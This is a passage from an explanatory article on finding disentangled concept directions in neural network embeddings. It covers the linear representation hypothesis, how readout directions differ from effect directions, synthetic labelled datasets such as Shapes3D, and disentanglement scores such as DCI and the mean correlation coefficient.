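# Recovering disentangled concept directions from neural network embeddings

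## What is a concept direction, and when are concepts entangled?

A neural network that processes images turns each picture into a list of numbers at each layer. The list at a chosen layer is the network's embedding of the picture, and the part of the network that produces it is the encoder. An embedding often has hundreds or thousands of entries. Their values result from training, and usually nobody has assigned a meaning to any of them. Researchers who work on concept directions study whether properties people can name, such as colour or size, still correspond to directions in the embedding space, and whether someone with only the trained network can find those directions.

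A computer program can draw a room containing one object from a few settings: wall colour, floor colour, and the object's colour, size and shape. These settings are the factors, the variables that generated the image and whose values the experimenter knows. A concept is any property a person can name and then look for in the embedding. In the drawn room the concepts and factors coincide, but a photograph has concepts without known factors. If the experimenter changes the wall from green to blue and leaves everything else alone, the encoder maps the two images to different points. If this change shifts the embedding in the same direction whatever object is in the room, then wall colour has a concept direction.

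The idea became popular through word embeddings, which give each word a vector. In 2013, researchers found that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The pattern was inconsistent from early on. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of the analogies on one type of test but fewer than 30% on a larger one. The general claim that networks represent concepts as directions is now called the linear representation hypothesis.

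### What isolated directions are for

*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof et al., 2023) opens with an example in which ResNet50, a standard image classifier, labelled a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern. An explanation by concepts divides the evidence for that label into contributions from darkness, fire or redness, and pumpkins. Darkness contributed because most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds, which had made the background a spurious cue. An engineer who knows this can add pictures of pumpkins in daylight to the training data, or remove the darkness component from the embedding and check whether the label changes.

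All of that depends on darkness having a contribution of its own. If the direction labelled "fire" also carries darkness, the explanation wrongly attributes the prediction to flames that aren't in the picture, and an edit aimed at one property changes another. A similar problem occurred in the real case. According to the appendix of *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, the published example is a cleaned-up version of an explanation that used single neurons of the classifier's last layer as concepts. The most active of these neurons was described as "candles, burning, flame, fire" but responded to very dark images, so anyone relying on the description would have wrongly attributed its effect to candles. The neuron contributed to jack-o'-lantern with a weight of 0.24 and to the correct answer, traffic light, with a weight of 0.15.

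*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example from medicine. Photographs of skin lesions sometimes show a plaster or a ruler beside the lesion, and the paper uses concept directions to correct classifiers that rely on such artefacts. It also mentions work that edits generated faces from not smiling to smiling by moving along a direction.

### The linear model

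Leemann and colleagues put the assumption behind all this into one equation. Stack the values of K factors into a vector z, and let e be the embedding, here also with K entries. Then

e = Dz,

where D is a K × K matrix. Its columns d₁, d₂, … are the effect directions: raise factor i by one unit, hold the rest fixed, and the embedding moves by dᵢ. Written out, e = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, one vector per factor, each scaled by that factor's value. Work on language models uses the same picture; *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises a hidden state as the sum of one vector for each concept present. D must also have full rank, meaning that no effect direction is a combination of the others. Otherwise two different scenes could share one embedding and no method could tell them apart.

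When the factors are known, an experimenter can estimate D directly. Leemann and colleagues do this by changing one factor several times, encoding the resulting images, and taking the main axis along which the embedding moved.

A discovery method has only the embeddings. It returns a matrix M whose rows are candidate directions, and it succeeds if Me recovers the factors up to order and scale. Formally, Me = PSz must hold for every z, where S is a diagonal matrix that rescales each factor and P is a permutation matrix that reorders them. With two factors, the output (5z₂, −z₁) is therefore a complete success, while (z₁ + 0.1z₂, z₂) is a small failure because its first entry mixes the two factors. Ignoring order and scale loses nothing important, since we can't tell from an embedding which factor the programmer listed first or what units size was measured in. Researchers call directions identifiable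 when a proof guarantees recovery in this sense under stated assumptions.

### Reading a concept and changing it take different directions

Suppose a two-number embedding of the room, with z₁ for wall colour on a scale from green to blue and z₂ for the object's size. Let the effect directions be d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. The embedding of a scene is

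e = (z₁ + 0.6z₂, 0.8z₂).

For wall colour 2 and size 1, this gives e = (2.6, 0.8). The obvious way to measure wall colour is to project e onto d₁, which gives z₁ + 0.6z₂ = 2.6. Increasing the object's size from 1 to 2 raises this measurement to 3.2, even though the wall colour is still 2.

The vector w₁ = (1, −0.75) does better. Its dot product with the embedding is 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, and for any scene it is z₁ + 0.6z₂ − 0.6z₂ = z₁. So w₁ is the readout direction for wall colour. It is the first row of the inverse of D, and the second row, (0, 1.25), returns z₂. w₁ works because it is perpendicular to d₂, so changes in size do not affect the measurement.

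It is just as easy to make the opposite error and use a readout direction to edit an embedding. Adding the effect direction d₁ makes the wall bluer and changes nothing else. Adding the readout direction w₁ instead raises z₁ by about 1.56 and lowers z₂ by about 0.94, so the wall becomes bluer and the object smaller. A concept's effect and readout directions point the same way only when its effect direction is orthogonal to those of all the other concepts.

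Brain imaging researchers met this problem before interpretability researchers did. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two sensors. One records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the best readout weights are (1, −1). A surgeon who assumed that large weights show where the signal is would look for it at the second sensor, which doesn't record it. In another example, two classes differ only in channel 1, yet the optimal classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Weighting channel 2 cancels noise that the channels share, which raises the correlation with the class label from 0.83 to 0.92.

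To fix this, they multiply the readout weights by the covariance matrix of the data and call the result an activation pattern. In the room example, the activation pattern is exactly d₁ if wall colour and size are uncorrelated. If the two have unit variance and correlation ρ, it is d₁ + ρd₂, which is one way that correlated labels bias the estimate.

The gap between readout directions and activation patterns is large in trained networks. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that predicts a concept from embeddings, and its weights are a readout direction. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared 150 such probes, over 25 tasks and two language models, with the difference between the average embeddings of the two classes. The activation pattern had a median cosine of 0.99 with that difference, while the raw probe weights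 had median cosines with the pattern of only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. Pahde and colleagues ran a stricter test by inserting artificial concepts into images, so they knew how each embedding changed. Across all 13 convolutional layers of an image classifier, patterns were closer to the true change than classifier weights were, but the weights separated the two classes better.

Steering means moving an embedding along a direction and observing what changes. It can also work when attempts to read the direction fail. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports vectors that steered language models to perform a task with over 90% accuracy, even though translating the same vectors into the model's vocabulary gave incoherent words. This translation is only one way to read the vectors, so a better one may exist.

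### Three things called entanglement

Papers use "entangled" for at least three conditions, and an argument about one often gets answered with evidence about another.

A coordinate, meaning a single entry of the embedding or a single neuron, can mix concepts by changing with more than one of them. The flame neuron that responded to darkness may be an example. The degree of mixing depends partly on which part of the network one examines. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that one can describe a language model's computation as sparsely with neurons from one part of the model as with the dictionaries that researchers train to replace them.

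Effect directions can overlap, meaning that they are not orthogonal. In the room example the cosine of 0.6 is an overlap in this sense.

Concepts can be correlated in the data. For example, darkness and jack-o'-lanterns occur together in photographs, whether or not anyone trains a network on them. Adding enough photographs of jack-o'-lanterns taken at noon would remove the correlation, but it wouldn't change an encoder that had already been trained.

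Small cases show how far these conditions come apart. Each row below gives two effect directions and the correlation between the two factors.

| Effect directions | Correlation of factors | Coordinates mix | Directions overlap | Concepts correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 | yes | no | no |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.8 | no | no | yes |
| (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | yes | yes | no |

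The one dependence among them is that overlapping effect directions always leave at least one mixed coordinate in the original embedding, because a dot product can be non-zero only if some coordinate is non-zero in both vectors. After recovery, overlap is possible without mixing. Applying the inverse of D gives new coordinates that are exactly z₁ and z₂, one concept each, while the effect directions in the original embedding still have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

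One also can't tell from the embeddings' statistics whether the condition holds. If the factors are independent and have equal variance, the two coordinates of the room embedding have a correlation of 0.51, which comes entirely from D. If the factors instead have a correlation of −0.6, the coordinates are uncorrelated, because the overlap and the correlation in the data cancel.

Overlap also depends on the units. If we double the first entry of every room embedding, no information is gained or lost, but d₁ becomes (2, 0), d₂ becomes (1.2, 0.8), and their cosine rises from 0.6 to 0.83. The first entry of the readout direction must be halved, giving (0.5, −0.75), to keep returning z₁. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, state the general rule that under an invertible change of coordinates A, an effect direction v becomes Av and a readout direction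 w becomes the inverse transpose of A times w. They point out that some networks allow such changes internally. The attention layers of a language model compare "query" vectors with "key" vectors by dot products, and in the basic design one can stretch all the queries along one axis and shrink all the keys to match without altering any output. The angle between two queries therefore depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights the network uses. So anyone who claims that two concepts are entangled because their directions are not orthogonal needs a reason to prefer the coordinates in which the angle was measured.

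In practice the three conditions tend to occur together. Leemann and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, on drawn rooms in which floor colour and wall colour were correlated. Single coordinates of the resulting embeddings then controlled both colours. In *ConceptBasis*, Zhou and Gerych (2026) separated two of the conditions on photographs of objects. They first estimated directions for 256 concepts in a fixed set of embeddings by taking the difference between the average embedding with and without each concept. The typical cosine between two directions (the root mean square) was 0.171. It fell to 0.111 when they instead fitted all the concepts jointly, so that each direction accounted for the presence of the others. About a third of the apparent overlap therefore came from concepts occurring together in the photographs. Random directions in the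 256-dimensional embedding space would give about 0.06, so some real overlap probably remained, though concepts missing from their list could account for part of it.

### How linear is "linear"?

The equation e = Dz is a strong claim, and much of the evidence offered for linear concepts supports only a weaker one. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) distinguish three notions of a linear concept. The weakest is linear separability, where some flat boundary divides the embeddings with the concept from those without it. A stronger notion is a shared direction, where changing the concept always moves the embedding in the same direction, but the distance can vary between scenes. The strongest is additivity, where both the direction and the distance are the same in every scene.

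Suppose that changing an object from grey to red moves a cube's embedding from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and a sphere's from (1, −1) to (1, 1). The two entries sum to 0 for both grey objects and 2 for both red ones, so a probe can separate the colors perfectly. But the cube moved by (2, 0) and the sphere by (0, 2), which are at right angles, so redness has no single direction here. The two changes would share a direction if the sphere had moved by (1, 0), and redness would be additive if it had moved by (2, 0), the same as the cube.

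Separability on training examples is weak evidence of a concept direction. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of concept directions in image classifiers, reports that all 148 concepts tested were perfectly separable on the training examples, because the embeddings had far more dimensions than there were examples. With that many dimensions, a boundary exists for almost any labelling, including a random one. Separability on fresh examples is better evidence, but it still does not establish a direction, as the cube and the sphere show.

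The evidence for shared directions is mixed. Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 image encoders on changes such as "two" to "three" and "clean" to "dirty". They paired similar images that differed in the concept and measured how well the resulting shifts in the embeddings lined up. Within one kind of picture, such as handwritten digits, the shifts aligned better than chance in 99.1% of tests. Between kinds, such as digits and raised fingers, they did so in only 52.2%. Shifts that align better than chance can still be far from parallel. For "two" to "three" in one encoder trained on labelled images, the average cosines within a kind were between 0.45 and 0.59, where a perfectly shared direction would give 1. Some of the shortfall must come from the pairing, since two photographs rarely differ in only one respect.

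*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) gives additivity a precise form, in which the embedding of a combination is the sum of one vector for each of its parts. Embeddings with this property occupy very few dimensions, and a generic set of embeddings does not have it, so finding even an approximate version is informative about the encoder. Writing e = Dz with one column per factor is a stronger assumption. An additive encoder may give red, green and blue three unrelated vectors, whereas a single column for colour places every hue on one straight line. Hues form a circle, and a concept like this may need several dimensions.

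## Which datasets come with known concepts to test against?

The factors behind a photograph are unknown, so nobody can be certain that a direction recovered from photographs holds only one concept. Researchers therefore do much of their testing on computer-drawn images. For instance, Leemann and colleagues trained their autoencoders on drawn rooms from a dataset called Shapes3D.

### Shapes3D

*3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) describes 480,000 colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each shows one object in a plain room, and six factors determine the picture.

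| Factor | Number of values | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Floor hue | 10 | evenly spaced between 0 and 1 |
| Wall hue | 10 | evenly spaced between 0 and 1 |
| Object hue | 10 | evenly spaced between 0 and 1 |
| Scale | 8 | evenly spaced |
| Shape | 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Orientation | 15 | evenly spaced between −30 and 30 degrees |

The dataset contains every combination of factor values exactly once, for a total of 10 × 10 × 10 × 8 × 4 × 15 = 480,000 images. The labels are exact because they are the numbers the program used to draw each image. The factors are also uncorrelated. For example, each wall hue appears equally often with each floor hue. If one coordinate of an embedding follows both hues across the whole dataset, a correlation between them in the test images can't be the reason.

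Because the dataset contains every combination of factors, it also has pairs of images that differ in a single factor. Burgess and Kim stored the images in a fixed order in which orientation changes fastest, then shape, and so on up to floor hue. The first image and the 4,801st therefore show the same object in the same pose on the same floor, but with a different wall colour. Each of 48,000 scenes appears with all ten wall colours. A researcher can test additivity directly by subtracting the embeddings of two such images to get the effect of one change of wall colour, then checking whether that effect is the same in all 48,000 scenes.

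A researcher can also hold out a combination, such as every image of a red sphere, for later testing. They can make two factors correlate as strongly as they like by sampling some combinations more often than others.

### How to make two factors correlate

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, start from the example of foot length and body height. Tall people tend to have long feet, though anyone can imagine one changing without the other. To study such cases under control, they introduced correlations into datasets whose factors were independent. The supplement to *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* spells out the procedure. With floor hue and object scale it goes like this:

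1. Express both factors as fractions of their range, u₁ and u₂, so that the smallest object has scale 0 and the largest has scale 1.
2. Give each combination the weight exp(−(u₁ − u₂)² / 2s²). The weight is 1 where the two fractions are equal and falls away on either side like a normal curve with standard deviation s.
3. Draw three to six times as many images as the final batch needs, all with equal probability.
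4. Draw the final batch from these, with replacement and in proportion to the weights. The other four factors don't enter the weight, so they stay uniform.

A smaller s means a stronger correlation. Consider the smallest object on a floor with the last hue, which is as far from equality as a combination can get. Compared with a combination where the fractions match, its weight is 0.36 at s = 0.7, 0.044 at s = 0.4 and about four in a million at s = 0.2. For factors with many evenly spaced values, these three settings correspond to ordinary correlation coefficients of about 0.16, 0.40 and 0.77. (Anyone copying the formula from the original paper should note that it prints the ratio that puts the two factors on one scale upside down.)

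At s = 0.2, the procedure also makes the extreme values of each factor appear about half as often as the middle ones, because half of the normal curve falls outside the grid at the extremes. This unevenness, as well as the correlation, may affect a recovery method that relies on the spread or shape of each factor's distribution.

To correlate more than one pair of factors, Leemann and colleagues weight the combinations by a normal distribution over all six. Some sets of correlations are impossible. For example, if A rises closely with B, and B with C, then A cannot fall as C rises. So they add the correlations one after another, starting each at 0.7 and shrinking it by a tenth at a time until the whole set is safely consistent.

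### What the correlated versions first showed

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on versions of Shapes3D, dSprites and MPI3D. Most were variational autoencoders, which treat the coordinates of their embedding as independent of each other, and were trained without labels. In one experiment they correlated the object's size in Shapes3D with the angle of view, then scored how hard it was to separate these two factors in the embedding. The average score was 0.08 without correlation and rose to 0.13, 0.26 and 0.38 as the correlation was strengthened by lowering a parameter, s, to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. For other pairs of factors it stayed near 0.09. When the correlation was strong, one coordinate typically varied with size and angle together, and a second varied with departures from that trend.

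They also proved a result that gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a model gives size and angle one coordinate each and treats the coordinates as independent. It will generate large objects at every angle, including combinations missing from the training images. Under the assumptions of the proof, a model with independent coordinates can match the correlated data perfectly only if those coordinates mix size and angle.

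The size of the effect depends heavily on the dataset. At the strongest correlation, the score rose only from 0.11 to 0.17 on dSprites and from 0.16 to 0.20 on MPI3D. A linear correction using 100 labelled images partly reversed the effect, lowering the Shapes3D score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor often separated the factors perfectly, even though the pairs followed the same correlation.

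In these experiments, the correlation was present during training, so it could change the encoder. A researcher can instead keep a trained encoder fixed and introduce the correlation only in the images used to fit directions. Any error that then appears comes from the fitting method. The two designs therefore measure different things, even when papers call both datasets "correlated Shapes3D".

### Hues form a circle and shapes have no order

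Three of the six factors in Shapes3D are hues, which are labelled with numbers even though they form a circle. Hues 0 and 1 are the same red, so 0.9 looks more like 0 than like 0.5. If an encoder places ten evenly spaced hues exactly on a circle in two dimensions, the embedding contains the hue perfectly, but the best linear readout of the hue number explains only 63% of its variance. A low score could therefore mean either that the encoder mixed up the colours or that it represented them as a circle. Predicting the sine and cosine of the hue angle avoids this problem, but uses two directions for one factor.

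Because hue is circular, it also complicates the recipe for correlating factors. If object hue rises with object size, the smallest and largest objects end up with neighbouring colours. Two of the five correlated datasets that Träuble and colleagues built involve object colour.

Shape is a category, and its codes from 0 to 3 are arbitrary, so it makes more sense to test for one direction per shape, such as sphere against everything else, than for a single direction along which shape increases. Träuble and colleagues similarly found that their linear correction could fail for factors without a natural order, and that a small nonlinear network did better.

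### Other datasets with every factor recorded

*dSprites* is a simpler dataset than Shapes3D. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) call it a "unit test" of disentanglement. Its images are white silhouettes that vary in shape, size, rotation and position. Rotation can be ambiguous, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

*On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) introduced MPI3D, a more realistic dataset of physical objects photographed on a purpose-built platform while the experimenters controlled the factors. The dataset also includes a simple and a realistic simulation of the same set-up. PUG: Animals, from *PUG* (2023), uses the Unreal game engine to place animals in detailed surroundings. If a classifier recognises an elephant on a road but not in a museum, the background must be responsible, since the elephant is the same digital model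 in both.

Cars3D shows cars from different viewpoints, and *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) gives its factor counts.

| Dataset | Images | Factors and number of values | Kind of picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 480,000 | floor hue 10, wall hue 10, object hue 10, scale 8, shape 4, orientation 15 | simple 3D rendering |
| dSprites | 737,280 | shape 3, scale 6, orientation 40, horizontal position 32, vertical position 32 | flat silhouettes |
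| Cars3D | 17,568 | car 183, elevation 4, azimuth 24 | rendered cars |
| MPI3D, real version | 1,036,800 | object colour 6, object shape 6, size 2, camera height 3, background colour 3, two positions with 40 each | photographs of a controlled scene |
| PUG: Animals | 215,040 | animal 70, background 64, size 3, texture 4, camera 4 | photorealistic rendering |

A recorded factor can combine several concepts. The 183 cars in Cars3D differ in colour, body shape and other features, but the dataset records these differences only as the car's identity. A score that matches "car" to a single coordinate would give an encoder little credit for a clean paint-colour direction. This may partly explain why results carry over so poorly between datasets. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), the method that did best on Shapes3D scored 0.947 out of 1 for how closely its coordinates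 matched the factors, but only 0.256 on Cars3D.

The realism of the images matters even when the factors stay the same. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) reports a model that scored about 0.95 for disentanglement on MPI3D when it was trained and tested on the same kind of image, whether simulated or real. When the researchers trained it on one kind and tested it on the other, the score fell to between 0.49 and 0.56. The objects and factors were the same, so the change in the images' appearance was enough to lower the score. Success on Shapes3D, with its flat colours and empty rooms, is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on photographs.

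Researchers still use all five datasets in 2026, though mostly to test new ways of training a model. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) uses Shapes3D, Cars3D and the simple simulated version of MPI3D to compare training methods for image generators. An earlier method often confused floor hue, wall hue and object shape, which the researchers could detect only because the images are labelled with all three. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* uses the labels only to score embeddings after training. *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2026) adds two more rendered datasets, Falcor3D and Isaac3D. On Shapes3D, all five methods it compares scored at least 0.98 out of 1 for how well the embedding predicts the factors. That part of the test is now too easy to rank methods, and only the scores for separating the factors still differ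 much.

Two other 2026 papers are closer to the problem of finding directions in a network that already exists. Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, tested sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an embedding as a sum of a few learned directions, by comparing their units with the known factors in dSprites and Shapes3D. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, passed images from PUG: Animals, dSprites and MPI3D through large encoders that other groups had trained on different images. They first reduced the datasets, for example by keeping only dSprites orientations below 90 degrees, which happens to remove the ambiguity of the square. They also added ten colours to the white dSprites silhouettes.

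A program can also write text with exact labels. Suppose a grammar builds sentences from four labelled choices: singular or plural subject, past or future tense, plain or negated verb, and indoor or outdoor setting. That gives 16 combinations, and the program can fill each with many different nouns and verbs. Pairs that differ in one concept are easy to produce, but other properties of the sentence can change too. For example, going from "the cook opened the window" to "the cook will open the window" changes the tense and also makes the sentence longer. A direction fitted to such pairs could encode sentence length along with tense unless the grammar varies length independently.

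### Photographs with some concepts labelled

Photographs have labels only for what somebody chose to record. CelebA contains about 200,000 pictures of celebrities' faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as smiling or wearing glasses. CUB has nearly 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for features like bill shape and wing colour. THINGS covers 1,854 kinds of everyday object, and researchers have derived properties for them from people's judgements of which objects are alike. Those properties describe how people see each kind of object, and may not vary between photographs of the same kind. FunnyBirds falls between photographs and simpler synthetic images. A program assembles cartoon birds from interchangeable beaks, eyes, wings, feet and tails, so an experimenter can swap one part and keep the rest of the bird the same.

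Labels for only some attributes are enough to test whether a readout for "smiling" works on new faces and whether it also responds to another labelled attribute, such as glasses. Resampling can reduce a correlation between two labelled attributes, but only if the dataset has enough examples of each combination. If just five of 1,000 photographs show a man wearing lipstick, weighting the four combinations of sex and lipstick equally gives those five a quarter of the total weight, and the fitted direction may then depend on incidental details such as their lighting.

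Resampling also cannot remove a correlation with an unlabelled attribute. If smiling people tend to stand in brighter light, the direction for smiling may include brightness, and this can't be detected from labels for smiles and glasses. CelebA has no second copy of each photograph in which only the smile differs, so there is no true effect direction to compare against. *PUG* describes a related problem with Nico++, a collection of real photographs of objects in various settings. Every picture has its own background, so when a model fails, it's unclear whether the object or the background caused the failure.

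Uselis and colleagues accept that no list of concepts will be complete and treat everything outside their list as unwanted variation. In *From Core to Detail*, Galperin and Köthe (2026) trained on CelebA without labels. Because nobody knows the true process behind natural images, they tested whether separate training runs produced the same features. Up to 150 features recurred across runs with their method, compared with at most 16 with variational autoencoders.

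Agreement between runs does not show that a feature is a concept. In one control experiment, they removed the layers that mix the pixels together, and about 1,830 of the 2,352 coordinates then matched between runs. Nearly all of these were single pixels carried over from the input.

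## How is the separation of recovered directions scored?

A method that recovers directions turns each embedding into a list of coordinates, each the dot product of the embedding with one direction. On a dataset like Shapes3D, researchers compare these coordinates with the known factors. Perfect recovery gives one coordinate per factor, up to order and scale. Most results fall short, and the scores used to measure the shortfall often give conflicting results.

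Take the two-number room embedding again, where the effect directions for wall colour (z₁) and object size (z₂) have a cosine of 0.6. Suppose a method finds both effect directions correctly but then uses them as readouts. Projecting the embedding onto each one gives

c₁ = z₁ + 0.6z₂ and c₂ = 0.6z₁ + z₂.

Each coordinate mainly follows one factor but contains a good deal of the other. If the factors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, commonly used scores for this pair range from 0.05 to 1.

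### DCI

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Eastwood and Williams introduced it in 2018, and Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, extended it. The calculation has five steps:

1. Train a predictor of each factor from all the recovered coordinates.
2. Record how much each coordinate contributed to each prediction. This gives an importance matrix with one row per coordinate and one column per factor, where each column sums to 1. For a linear predictor, the importances are the absolute weights, after scaling all coordinates to the same variance.
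3. For disentanglement, divide each row by its sum to get shares p₁, p₂, …, and compute the entropy −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, using the number of factors as the base of the logarithm. The coordinate's score is one minus this entropy. Average over the coordinates, weighting each by its total importance.
4. For completeness, do the same with the columns, using the number of coordinates as the base, and average over the factors.
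5. For informativeness, take one minus the prediction error.

Disentanglement is high when each coordinate matters for only one factor, and completeness is high when each factor depends on only one coordinate. Because the scores are based on entropy, even a small share of importance on a second factor lowers disentanglement sharply. With two factors, a coordinate that has 90% of its importance on one of them has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47, so it scores 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. An even split scores 0. The scale also changes with the number of factors. On Shapes3D, which has six, the same 90–10 split would score 0.82, and an even split between two factors would score 0.61.

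For the pair c₁ and c₂, a linear predictor recovers wall colour exactly as (c₁ − 0.6c₂)/0.64. The importances of c₁ and c₂ are therefore in the ratio 1 to 0.6, or 0.625 and 0.375 when normalized. For size, the two values are swapped. This gives a score of 0.05 for both disentanglement and completeness, and 1 for informativeness.

The wrong coordinate can also get a low score. Before any projection, the two entries of the room embedding are z₁ + 0.6z₂, which mixes the factors, and 0.8z₂, which is purely size. A linear predictor of size uses only the second entry, but a predictor of wall colour uses both, because it uses the second to subtract size from the first. The entries' rows in the importance matrix are therefore (0.66, 0) and (0.34, 1), so the mixed entry scores a perfect 1 and the pure one 0.18. Haufe and colleagues' two-sensor example shows the same confusion.

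Perfect scores are more reliable than middling ones. Eastwood and colleagues proved that when the predictor is linear and there are as many coordinates as factors, all on the same scale, the coordinates are the factors up to order and sign if disentanglement, completeness and informativeness all equal 1.

Below that ceiling, the score depends heavily on the choice of predictor. Eastwood and colleagues scored the raw pixels of MPI3D photographs as if they were an embedding. Disentanglement was 0.22 with a small neural network as the predictor and 0.84 with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. A β-VAE, an autoencoder trained under extra pressure to separate the factors, scored 0.46 with the neural network, about twice as high as the pixels, and 0.39 with the random forest, less than half as high. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) criticises the tree-based version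 for relying on how often the trees split on each coordinate. It found that the result is sensitive to the trees' settings, and argues that the problem grows with the number of coordinates.

The disentanglement score also depends on how importances are normalised. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) proves that the score stays at 1 when a set of coordinates loses some factors entirely, but in one of the paper's experiments it falls steadily as factors are dropped. A difference in normalisation may explain this. Suppose only one coordinate remains, which follows wall colour exactly, and size is lost. With unscaled importances, its row is (1, 0) and it scores 1. If every column must sum to 1, any importance the coordinate has for size by chance, however small, is scaled up to 1. Its row becomes (1, 1) and the score drops to 0.

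### Explicitness

Eastwood and colleagues added explicitness because two embeddings can contain the same information in forms that are easier or harder to use. They train predictors of increasing capacity and plot the prediction error against capacity. They then divide the area between this curve and its lowest point by the area that would result if the error fell in a straight line from that of a baseline guess to the best possible value. Explicitness is one minus this ratio.

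Suppose three predictors of evenly increasing capacity have errors of 1, 0.5 and 0, where a baseline guess has error 1. Explicitness is then 0. If the errors are 1, 1 and 0, explicitness is −0.5, and if the simplest predictor already has no error, it is 1. Pure noise gives errors of 1, 1 and 1, and its explicitness is also 1 because a larger predictor never improves on the smallest one, so explicitness means little without informativeness.

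Explicitness does not measure mixing. Eastwood and colleagues tested labels that they had mixed together almost evenly. In theory, these mixed labels have a disentanglement of 0, and an explicitness of 1 when the series of predictors starts with a linear one. With random forests, which handle weighted sums poorly, explicitness fell to 0.72 on MPI3D.

Across 30 embeddings, explicitness correlated at 0.96 with the performance of linear predictors on 14 new tasks, while disentanglement correlated much more weakly. But the tasks were to predict weighted sums of the factors, or whether a factor was above its median, so they closely resembled what explicitness already measures. The results therefore don't show that disentanglement is useless for tasks that require changing or inspecting one factor at a time.

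### Mean correlation coefficient

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the usual score in work on identifiability. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers in the field and found that 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI. MCC is the average absolute correlation between the recovered coordinates and the factors they are matched to. The matching is one to one and maximizes the sum of these correlations.

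In the example, c₁ has a correlation of 0.86 with wall colour and 0.51 with size, and c₂ has the reverse. The best match is c₁ with wall colour and c₂ with size, which gives an MCC of 0.86. This average leaves out the weaker correlations, which is why MCC is so much higher than the disentanglement score of 0.05.

This becomes a serious problem when the factors are correlated. Joshi and colleagues derived a formula for exactly this kind of mixing. If the factors have correlation ρ, the MCC of c₁ and c₂ is

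(1 + 0.6ρ) / √(1.36 + 1.2ρ).

MCC rises from 0.86 at ρ = 0 to 0.93 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.99 at ρ = 0.9, although the coordinates mix the factors in the same proportions throughout. As ρ decreases from 0, MCC falls to 0.80 at ρ = −0.6, then climbs back towards 1. Coordinates that score 0.99 on strongly correlated data could therefore score only 0.86 on ordinary Shapes3D. In their simulations, MCC for mixed coordinates reached 0.97.

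One variant replaces the ordinary correlation with a rank correlation, so that a coordinate still scores 1 if it rises with its factor along a curve. Another omits the one-to-one matching and takes the best coordinate for each factor, even if two factors share it. If one coordinate is z₁ + z₂ and the other is noise, this version gives 0.71, while matching forces one factor onto the noise and gives 0.35. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) use the version without matching in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They also split concepts such as sentiment into one yes-or-no variable per value, since "positive", "neutral" and "negative" may not lie along one line.

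MCC can also be too low. When an embedding places hues on a circle, neither the sine nor the cosine of the angle tracks the hue by itself. Joshi and colleagues found an MCC of about 0.85 for factors encoded this way, and about 0.65 when they spread each factor over ten coordinates. The disentanglement score, computed with a nonlinear predictor, stayed near 1.

R² is the share of each factor's variance that a predictor, usually linear, explains from all the coordinates together. The correlation in the example does not affect it, because c₁ and c₂ determine both factors exactly at any ρ. But any invertible mixing of the factors also has an R² of 1, so a high R² does not show that they are separated. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) reports both MCC and R² for this reason. On a version of Shapes3D, rotating an embedding raised its MCC to near the maximum while R² stayed the same,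 so the factors were already present but mixed across coordinates.

### Scores based on information and variance

Mutual information measures how much knowing a coordinate reduces uncertainty about a factor. It captures relationships of any shape, including nonlinear ones that correlation can miss. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) uses it to define the mutual information gap (MIG). The gap for each factor is the difference between the two highest mutual information values among the coordinates, divided by the factor's entropy, which is the total uncertainty about it. MIG is the average of these gaps over all factors.

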